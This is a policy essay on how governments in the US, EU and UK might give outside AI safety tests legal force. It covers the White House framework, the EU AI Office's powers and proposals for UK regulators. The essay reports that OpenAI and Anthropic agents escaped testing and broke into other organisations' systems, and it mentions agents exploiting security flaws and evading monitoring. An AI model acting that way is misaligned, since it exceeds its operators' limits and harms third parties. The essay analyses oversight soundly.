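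Developers need not take part. The order bars using this section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance" or similar scheme, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

The standards centre's role is uncertain. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work the centre was already doing, and a national security memo from the same period left the centre out of its section on AI threats. Reuters later reported that the centre has a role in the framework, without saying what it is.

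On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was finished. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official gave no details of what the government would measure or how it would report results. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. "Trusted partners" outside the government may also receive the models early, according to *White House finalizes AI security testing framework* (Herald Business).

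It is therefore unclear what happens when a model does badly in a test. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027 and gives it to the testers on 30 January, and they find that it can break into a bank's network without human help. The developer would have the same choices as after a British test, including releasing the model unchanged. The public does not know whether the testers must put their finding in writing, how soon they must do so, or who would decide whether a fix had worked.

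The framework appears to give the government no way to stop a release, but the government has other powers, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June. A developer with a bad test result might reasonably fear the same treatment and agree to delay its release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how much official machinery it creates. If developers give way under such pressure, the tests have more force than the order suggests, but outsiders cannot examine the government's reasons.

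Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or say that a test took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. His remark does not show what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything.

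The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House in September to release the framework. The Protect Democracy Project, another nonprofit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the national cyber director's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

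The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold. That doesn't justify hiding the procedure, because the government could publish how many models it has tested and what it expects of a developer after a bad result without revealing the questions.

A better argument against treating test results as a pass or fail is that the tests are still immature. Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI evaluation, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older methods might check only that an agent had booked the right flight and miss a serious mistake it made in the process. A government that blocked releases based on such tests would sometimes block the wrong ones. But the tests' immaturity is also a reason to publish the methods, so that other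 researchers can find the faults.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies' commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

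An opinion column, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), says that each developer also agreed to embed outside evaluators in its laboratories. This may be a loose description of the external auditor. An auditor might review a company's paperwork once a year, whereas an embedded evaluator could watch the company train a model.

Trump described the accord as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. It is voluntary, and no law penalises the companies for breaking it. By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor them. The Federal Trade Commission might take action for consumer deception against a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it. Such a case would punish the false claim but might not fix the safety problem.

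Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role remains for government testing if the largest companies are encouraged to set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. The companies can limit what those evaluators see and can stop using them. An auditor who depends on the company for access and future work is less free to criticise it than the transportation safety board is to criticise the FAA.

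Townhall defends the accord as better than years of agency rulemaking. The workplace safety agency's failure to issue a general dust standard in nearly twenty years shows that slow rulemaking is a real concern. The companies could start on their promises at once, which is a reason to begin with an accord, but Congress could still write its main commitments into law later.

### Guidance on rogue agents

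NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision.

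The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not the primary cause of a control incident. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. The definitions also cover harm outside computer networks, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment.

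Under the advice, developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes, and should keep agents away from the logs of their behaviour. After an incident, a developer should shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. Humans should verify the important facts, with cross-checks by AI models from a different family. Before restarting the agents, the developer should test whether its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

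The company's leaders then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In Japan, the nuclear regulator makes the comparable decision about restarting a reactor. After making any legally required reports, the developer may share information about incidents and near misses with the standards centre and the NSA. A developer can ignore all ten practices without breaking any law.

The guidance could still acquire some legal weight. Two lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect it to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If an agent damaged a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital could argue in court that the developer acted unreasonably by not keeping the recommended logs. This would help only after the damage, and only if the hospital could afford to sue.

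Parnes argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance asks developers to notify organisations whose systems an agent has compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with those dealing with the damage. But it gives victims no right to any of this, which supports Parnes's criticism. According to its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST plans more work on sharing information and on who is responsible for what.

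### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said the reason for the move was coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

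AP reported on 8 November, citing two former officials, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Evidence supports the fear that the centre will be silenced, since White House officials had already stopped it from publishing assessments in June. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect this in unpublished work. The hope that the centre will gain influence is also plausible. The June memo left it out when it was further from the White House, and being in the Commerce Department had not protected its director or its reports. But AP still reported its budget as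 $10 million.

The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology advisers. It added that he would ensure continued American leadership. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He thought this overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

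Later that month the White House replaced Cairncross. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the change as saying that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job. According to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became acting national cyber director while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, waited for Senate confirmation. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI, so he temporarily runs both that effort and the office that declined to release the testing documents.

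## European Union: the AI Office and its scientific panel

Developers have less freedom in the European Union than in Britain, where Anthropic could keep a new model from testers in September 2026 without breaking any law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information about an advanced model, evaluate it, require changes and take it off the market. A panel of 60 outside scientists advises the Commission and can send it a formal warning about a dangerous model. The Commission then has two weeks to decide whether to act, and the panel's rules do not require it to explain a decision to do nothing.

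### A regulator inside the Commission

The EU's AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. The AI Office enforces these rules, but it is not a separate agency. The Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the Office means the Commission (definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, security and democracy, is responsible for the Office.

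The Office therefore has no legal independence from politicians who have aims besides safety. The Commission conducts the EU's trade policy, and the Office helps to promote European AI. A notice on the Commission's page about the panel invites European AI companies to present their products to a network of innovation hubs. This conflict of interest is milder than the one in Japan's economy ministry before Fukushima, because most leading models come from American companies that the Commission has little reason to protect. It would be more serious in a case against a European developer such as Mistral.

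Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also evaluate their models, try to break the models' safeguards, reduce the risks, guard against cyber attacks and report serious incidents, according to Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site. These extra duties still apply if a provider releases its model openly.

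| Article of the Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information by a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself, for example if the documents are insufficient |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, or restrict or withdraw the model |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The fines also apply to providers that ignore a request, answer it misleadingly or obstruct an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company with €20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to €600 million for ignoring a request. By contrast, the U.S. Energy Secretary risked no penalty when he left the nuclear weapons safety board's letter of April 2026 unanswered.

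The Commission has no power of prior approval, so a dangerous model could be on sale while it gathers evidence.

### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is for providers of models with systemic risk. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. Those that sign can use the code to show that they comply. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies that don't sign to meet the same standards in some other way.

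Suppose two developers must each assess whether their model could help someone attack a power grid, and only one has signed the code of practice. The signatory can follow the steps in the code's safety chapter and show the AI Office its records. The other developer has to convince the Office that its own method is good enough, which may well take more work.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, whereas a company that stayed out of the White House accord would have no such duties.

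### Who sits on the panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the rules for the scientific panel. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts after a public call. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of those countries can have no more than three nationals on the panel, and must have at least one if a suitable candidate applies. Members serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission opened its call in June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026. Most work in universities. The members include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI.

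During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that might compromise them, including any that arise through close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The ban does not cover past employment. That is probably sensible, since few people outside the companies have worked on the largest models, but it leaves the panel open to the same doubts as the British institute.

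The rules protect panel members from the companies better than from the Commission. The Commission can remove a member only if the member resigns or breaches the conditions on independence and confidentiality, but it could decline to renew the member's term after two years. It also appoints the chair, currently Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Commission's in-house research centre run the secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure.

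The two bodies may also share an adviser. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, was appointed lead scientific adviser, a post that supports the Office's testing of models. The same name appears on the list of panel members. If he holds both positions, he could vote on a warning to the office he advises.

### A qualified alert, step by step

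The panel's formal warning is called a qualified alert. It goes through five steps.

1. Grounds. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Act presumes the second if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.
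2. Evidence. Members can start work on an alert without being asked, and can hold hearings. They cannot demand documents from a developer. The panel member leading the task must ask the AI Office to do so, with the backing of at least a third of the panel, and show that the task is impossible without the documents.
3. Vote. More than half of all members must agree, so a full panel needs 31 votes.
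4. Contents. The alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure system.
5. Decision. The Office has two weeks to evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. If it decides to act, it must first inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. If not, it closes the alert.

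The two weeks start only once the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. If the panel sends an alert on 1 March 2027, the deadline is 15 March. If the Office asks a question on 12 March and the panel answers on 26 March, the deadline moves to 9 April. The regulation does not limit how often the Office may ask for more information, so a reluctant Office could delay a decision for some time.

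Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert (ai-act-law.eu), so it can decline to act on a well-founded alert that 31 experts support.

The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert from the panel. It does require reasons when the Office refuses to request documents for the panel, or refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help. EU law generally requires the institutions to give reasons for their legal acts, and a lawyer might argue that closing an alert is such an act, but this is uncertain. EU aviation law, by contrast, plainly obliges an airline to explain why it will not follow a safety recommendation.

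It makes sense for the Commission to make the decision, because the panel may have seen only part of the evidence and the Commission has to defend any order in court. But these reasons don't justify leaving the panel without an explanation. The Office will already have evaluated the alert and could send the panel a short, confidential one.

### An adviser without a known alert

The panel had issued no publicly known alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work without mentioning one. An alert could still have gone unpublished. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but the publication rule does not mention alerts by name.

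In August 2025 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission was relying on alerts from the scientific panel to look into possible violations during the year before its own powers took effect. The Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert in the first ten months of that period.

The panel has had some influence by a less formal route. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Virkkunen about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the information requests the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores these requests, whereas the panel cannot compel answers itself. Contributing questions is a quick way to provide outside expertise when the Commission already wants to act. An alert would matter more if the Commission did not want to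 act, but nobody has yet seen how the Commission would respond to one.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq. It sent developers of some of the most advanced models requests about security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the Office. Some of the companies that received requests were Chinese.

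Later requests concerned the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the Office had found the documents volunteered by the companies to be insufficient.

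In early November the Office sent both companies more specific questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Office wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. She said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission also asked what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security since the escapes.

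Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, cites unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore used only the mildest of its powers so far, and has not publicly ordered any developer to change or withdraw a model.

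### Models that escape during a test

The agents escaped while the companies were still testing the models, which may be the hardest legal problem in any case against the companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models in testing, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and some say it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

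On that view, a developer could run a badly contained test without breaching the Act until an agent escaped, so the rules would do little to make developers prevent escapes. It would also weaken the power to evaluate models before release, which Stan (2026) described in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, because a developer could say that an unreleased model was still being tested.

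Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument fits the purpose of a risk assessment better, because developers ought to assess risks before anything goes wrong. It also fits Virkkunen's claim, reported by Arab48, that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But the Act exempts some research, and the companies would presumably argue that their tests are exempt. If they won, a qualified alert about a model in testing might also lead to no action.

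### Documents, staff and trade

The Commission still relies heavily on what developers tell it. Virkkunen acknowledged that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and the threat of a fine for misleading answers cannot make a company disclose information it does not have. Deliberate deception is harder to rule out, as Japan's nuclear regulator found at Hamaoka.

The Commission can check a company's documents by evaluating the model itself, and it has set up channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from businesses that build on a model. Its powers of physical inspection are narrower. Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises and conduct interviews when an AI system is built by the same company as the underlying model, which presumably covers many chatbots, but lists no such powers over the models themselves. An evaluation could show that a model is good at hacking,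 but it would be less useful for finding out how many times agents had escaped from a company's computers.

The Office may also have too few staff to assess replies from dozens of companies, investigate incidents and decide on alerts within two weeks. The panel adds expertise, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate models. But most members have university jobs, and the Commission pays them only for tasks the Office has requested. Experts who prepare alerts on their own initiative are unpaid, which does little to encourage such alerts.

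The Commission's enforcement of another law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that cases against AI developers could be slow. It has supervised large online platforms under that law since 2023 and has provisionally found breaches in 20 cases, but has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German newspaper report from December 2026. Some investigations have lasted years. The Commission says that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants better services more than fines. It recently closed proceedings against Facebook and Instagram over a cumbersome complaints form after their owner, Meta, promised improvements. That approach is reasonable for a complaints form, but the Commission may not have years to negotiate over an AI model that can break into other companies' networks.

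Pressure from Washington could slow the AI Office further. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and civil society groups still urged the Commission to use its AI powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

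The Google fine is some evidence that the Commission will penalise American companies despite the threats, and it has also fined Musk's X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Restricting a leading AI model would be a bigger step, because European businesses would lose a tool that their American competitors kept. The Commission would have to weigh that loss, and any American tariffs, against a danger that its scientists might have identified.

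## Ways to give outside findings about AI legal weight

The European Commission can order changes to a dangerous AI model, but it is free to ignore its own scientists when they warn about one. Britain and the United States have no AI regulator to receive such a warning, so the developer decides how to respond. In 2026, legislators, campaigners and some developers proposed ways to change this.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 15 March 2027. On 5 March a public institute reports that its staff got past one of the model's safeguards in an afternoon. The safeguard is a filter meant to stop the model from helping people break into company networks. The developer thinks a proper repair would take four weeks. The law determines what the developer must do next.

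| Arrangement | What the developer must do | Who decides on the release | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing | The developer | It can release the model unchanged |
| Duty to respond within 90 days | Reply by 3 June | The developer | It has complied once it gives reasons |
| Prior approval | Wait for consent | The institute or another licensing body | The release is illegal |
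| Separate regulator | Obey any order to delay | The regulator, if it acts by 15 March | The regulator can suspend the service |
| Compulsory audit | Let an approved auditor test the model | The developer, unless the law makes a pass a condition of release | Refusing the audit is illegal |
| Evaluators embedded by pledge | Nothing, in law | The developer | It breaks a public promise |
| Accident board | Nothing before an accident | The developer | The board can criticise it afterwards |

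### A right to test and a duty to reply

Britain's AI Security Institute needs a developer's consent to test a model, and in September 2026 Anthropic withheld a model from it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, lists the lack of a legal right of access as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the developer and government testers disagree about a model's safety.

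A right of access would not settle such a disagreement, but a more independent institute might state its side more freely. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, proposed setting up the institute by statute as a technical body with operational freedom and no regulatory powers. The proposal was modelled on the National Data Guardian, who advises on health data and has statutory independence from the health department, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. The paper also warned ministers about the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory centre that became less effective because it never gained its intended independence.

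Legislators could add a duty to respond, like the one that gives the US Department of Transportation 90 days to answer accident investigators' recommendations. But 90 days is too long for AI. In the example, the deadline would fall on 3 June, when the model would have been on sale for 80 days and the developer might already be preparing its successor.

A better rule would forbid the release until the developer had replied in writing. This would be a small burden, since the developer could reply the same afternoon, but the developer would have to explain why it considered the failure tolerable, and a court could read that explanation after a break-in. Legislators could also copy the procedure for American nuclear weapons plants, where the Energy Secretary can reject a recommendation only by refusing it twice and reporting the second refusal to Congress. A determined developer could still release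 the model with the faulty filter.

### Making the institute the regulator

The campaign group ControlAI wants to give the institute itself the power to stop developers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences:

- A training licence for models that need more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. Applicants would have to show how they would reduce the risks and shut the model down.
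- A compute licence for large data centres and cloud companies, which would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application licence for companies that build products on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the product added no significant capabilities.

A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The plan has no separate licence for releasing a finished model, so on 5 March the institute would have to rely on the board's shutdown power or the conditions of the training licence.

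A simple rule of prior approval, like Japan's for reactors, would be clearer. The developer could not release the model until the institute consented, so it would have a good reason to submit the model much earlier. An opinion piece, Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), compares this approach to the rules for medicines, under which laboratories can experiment freely but must prove a drug safe before pharmacies sell it. The comparison is useful, but drug trials often take years, and an AI model would usually be outdated after even a one-year approval process.

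ControlAI would also ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and those that improve other AI systems. Developers already use AI to build their next models, so the second ban would outlaw much of their current work, which goes far beyond giving legal weight to a test result.

The group has also drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the human authorities (Mondaq, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers have backed a ban, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. The bill would probably not apply to the model in the example, which has a weak filter but need not be close to superintelligent.

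In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute opposed making the AI safety institute a regulator, arguing that developers would stop trusting it as a technical body. A licensing body also has an interest in defending its approvals. If the safety institute approved the repaired model in April and someone used it to break into a hospital in May, the institute would have to investigate its own decision.

### A separate regulator

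*Guardrails for growth*, a paper by MPs, would leave testing to the institute and give a new regulator the power to act. It calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers and Law, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. The regulator would enforce the limits and could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use.

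The regulator could also pause risky training and testing, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

In the example, the institute would send its finding to the regulator on a Friday, six working days before the release date, counting that Friday. In that time the regulator would have to hear the developer's case, decide whether the faulty filter exceeded the limits set by ministers, and write an order that could survive a court challenge. That is probably too little time for a final decision, so the regulator would need the power to hold the release for perhaps 30 days while it investigated, which is long enough for the four-week repair. The developer would lose a month of sales, but the hold would expire unless the regulator could justify extending it.

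Other groups have proposed a regulator. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recommended a flexible regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI development through broad principles. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator with strong enforcement powers. The committee found that existing regulators cannot test AI systems before release, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*.

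Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposes a single AI regulator. In a Lords debate in June, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), he said existing regulators should adopt common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. This approach makes sense for a bank's use of AI, because the bank already has a regulator that understands banking. It is less suitable for an unreleased model that no bank or hospital uses yet.

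Ministers have moved slightly towards intervention. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the MPs' committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

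The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants independent experts to check AI developers, but those experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). None of his four principles for AI safety calls for a regulator. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and hopes the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. The MPs' committee supports an international agreement but says ministers must not delay safeguards at home while they pursue one.

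### Registered auditors and compulsory audits

California has started by regulating the auditors, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

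On 18 November four experts advising California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed making audits compulsory. The state would set the safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing while training, developing and deploying their models. The experts included Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies how to design legal and regulatory systems for AI.

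The proposals also address auditors' dependence on the companies. Evaluators sign contracts with the developers they assess, as the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of the testing nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers.

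Under the experts' plan, California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or lacked technical skill. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the experts also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. This would help more than licensing alone, because a developer could not replace an auditor that had embarrassed it.

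In the example, an assigned auditor could repeat the institute's test and compare the result with the state's standard. California's legislators would still have to decide whether failing an audit blocks a release. If it does not, the developer could publish the bad result and release the model anyway.

The experts would also let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. An official could more easily justify using that power against a model that is already attacking other people's computers than against an unreleased model with a weak filter. The experts also proposed letting the state limit the use of AI to design new AI, which is more flexible than ControlAI's outright ban.

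None of this is law yet, and legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. The evaluators would check safety practices, monitor the development of new models and report incidents. But the pledges did not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

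Embedded evaluators could learn about a faulty filter weeks before a government institute received the finished model. In the example, the developer could then start the four-week repair in February, but it could also ignore its evaluators and release on schedule.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but staff who fear for their jobs may be less candid with an evaluator working in the same office. California's experts proposed extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would help with this.

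METR's recent work at Anthropic gives some idea of what an evaluator can achieve on a company's terms. METR interviewed staff and saw confidential data, including test scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish those conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material.

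Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He also said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised. The worry about speeding up rivals is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a government body bound to secrecy. A law could let companies redact the public version but require them to give the full one to a regulator.

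Anthropic and OpenAI both now say they want legislation. In a second essay in November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out principles for an AI law, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He presented them as a minimum and opposed any broad federal law that would override state rules, according to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules with independent assessments and criteria for when development should slow or stop. TechRadar noted that rich companies can afford expensive testing more easily than smaller ones, though OpenAI wants the rules to focus on the biggest developers.

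### An accident board for AI

Legislators could also create an investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. It would examine incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, with similar powers to gather evidence and no power to give orders.

An accident board would do nothing about the faulty filter before 15 March. If someone later used the model to rob a bank, the board could find out who at the company had read the institute's warning and why the release went ahead. It could also criticise the institute for testing too late or the regulator for failing to act, and neither of them would be good at criticising itself.

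The board would need to hear about incidents quickly, including those that ended without serious harm. India's rail safety commission did not learn of the earlier faults at Balasore in time. California's experts want developers to report critical incidents to the state within 48 hours, down from the current 15 days. The British MPs want compulsory reports of near misses as well. These duties would be useful even without a new board, because a regulator could use the same reports.

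### How much to trust a test

Many researchers doubt that today's tests are good enough to support binding decisions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that tests are less reliable for groups of agents than for a single model.

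Their doubts apply more to some findings than to others. A test that finds no dangerous behaviour may have missed it, and a prediction that a model would deceive its users in future may be wrong. But if an institute gets past a filter, the developer can repeat the steps to check. In the example, the disagreement would be about how much harm the faulty filter could cause. The developer might argue, as OpenAI did about GPT-5, that it would notice an attacker and close the account. A regulator would have to judge that argument, which is another reason to start with a short hold rather than a permanent ban.

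Some commentators distrust the lawmakers more than the tests. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* agrees that developers face no binding safety standards but opposes imposing any for now, doubting that policymakers could design them well. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would avoid creating a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. They would first give the public and the government more information about automated AI research and build up the government's expertise.

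This concern is reasonable, because a regulator with a broad power to stop "unsafe" models could use it against a company whose chief executive had annoyed the government. The risk is much smaller if the regulator can act only on a failure that others can reproduce, must publish its reasons and has to lift the hold within weeks. This narrower power would miss some dangers, including slow ones that no single test reveals, but it would deal with the faulty filter.

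### Whether developers would share less

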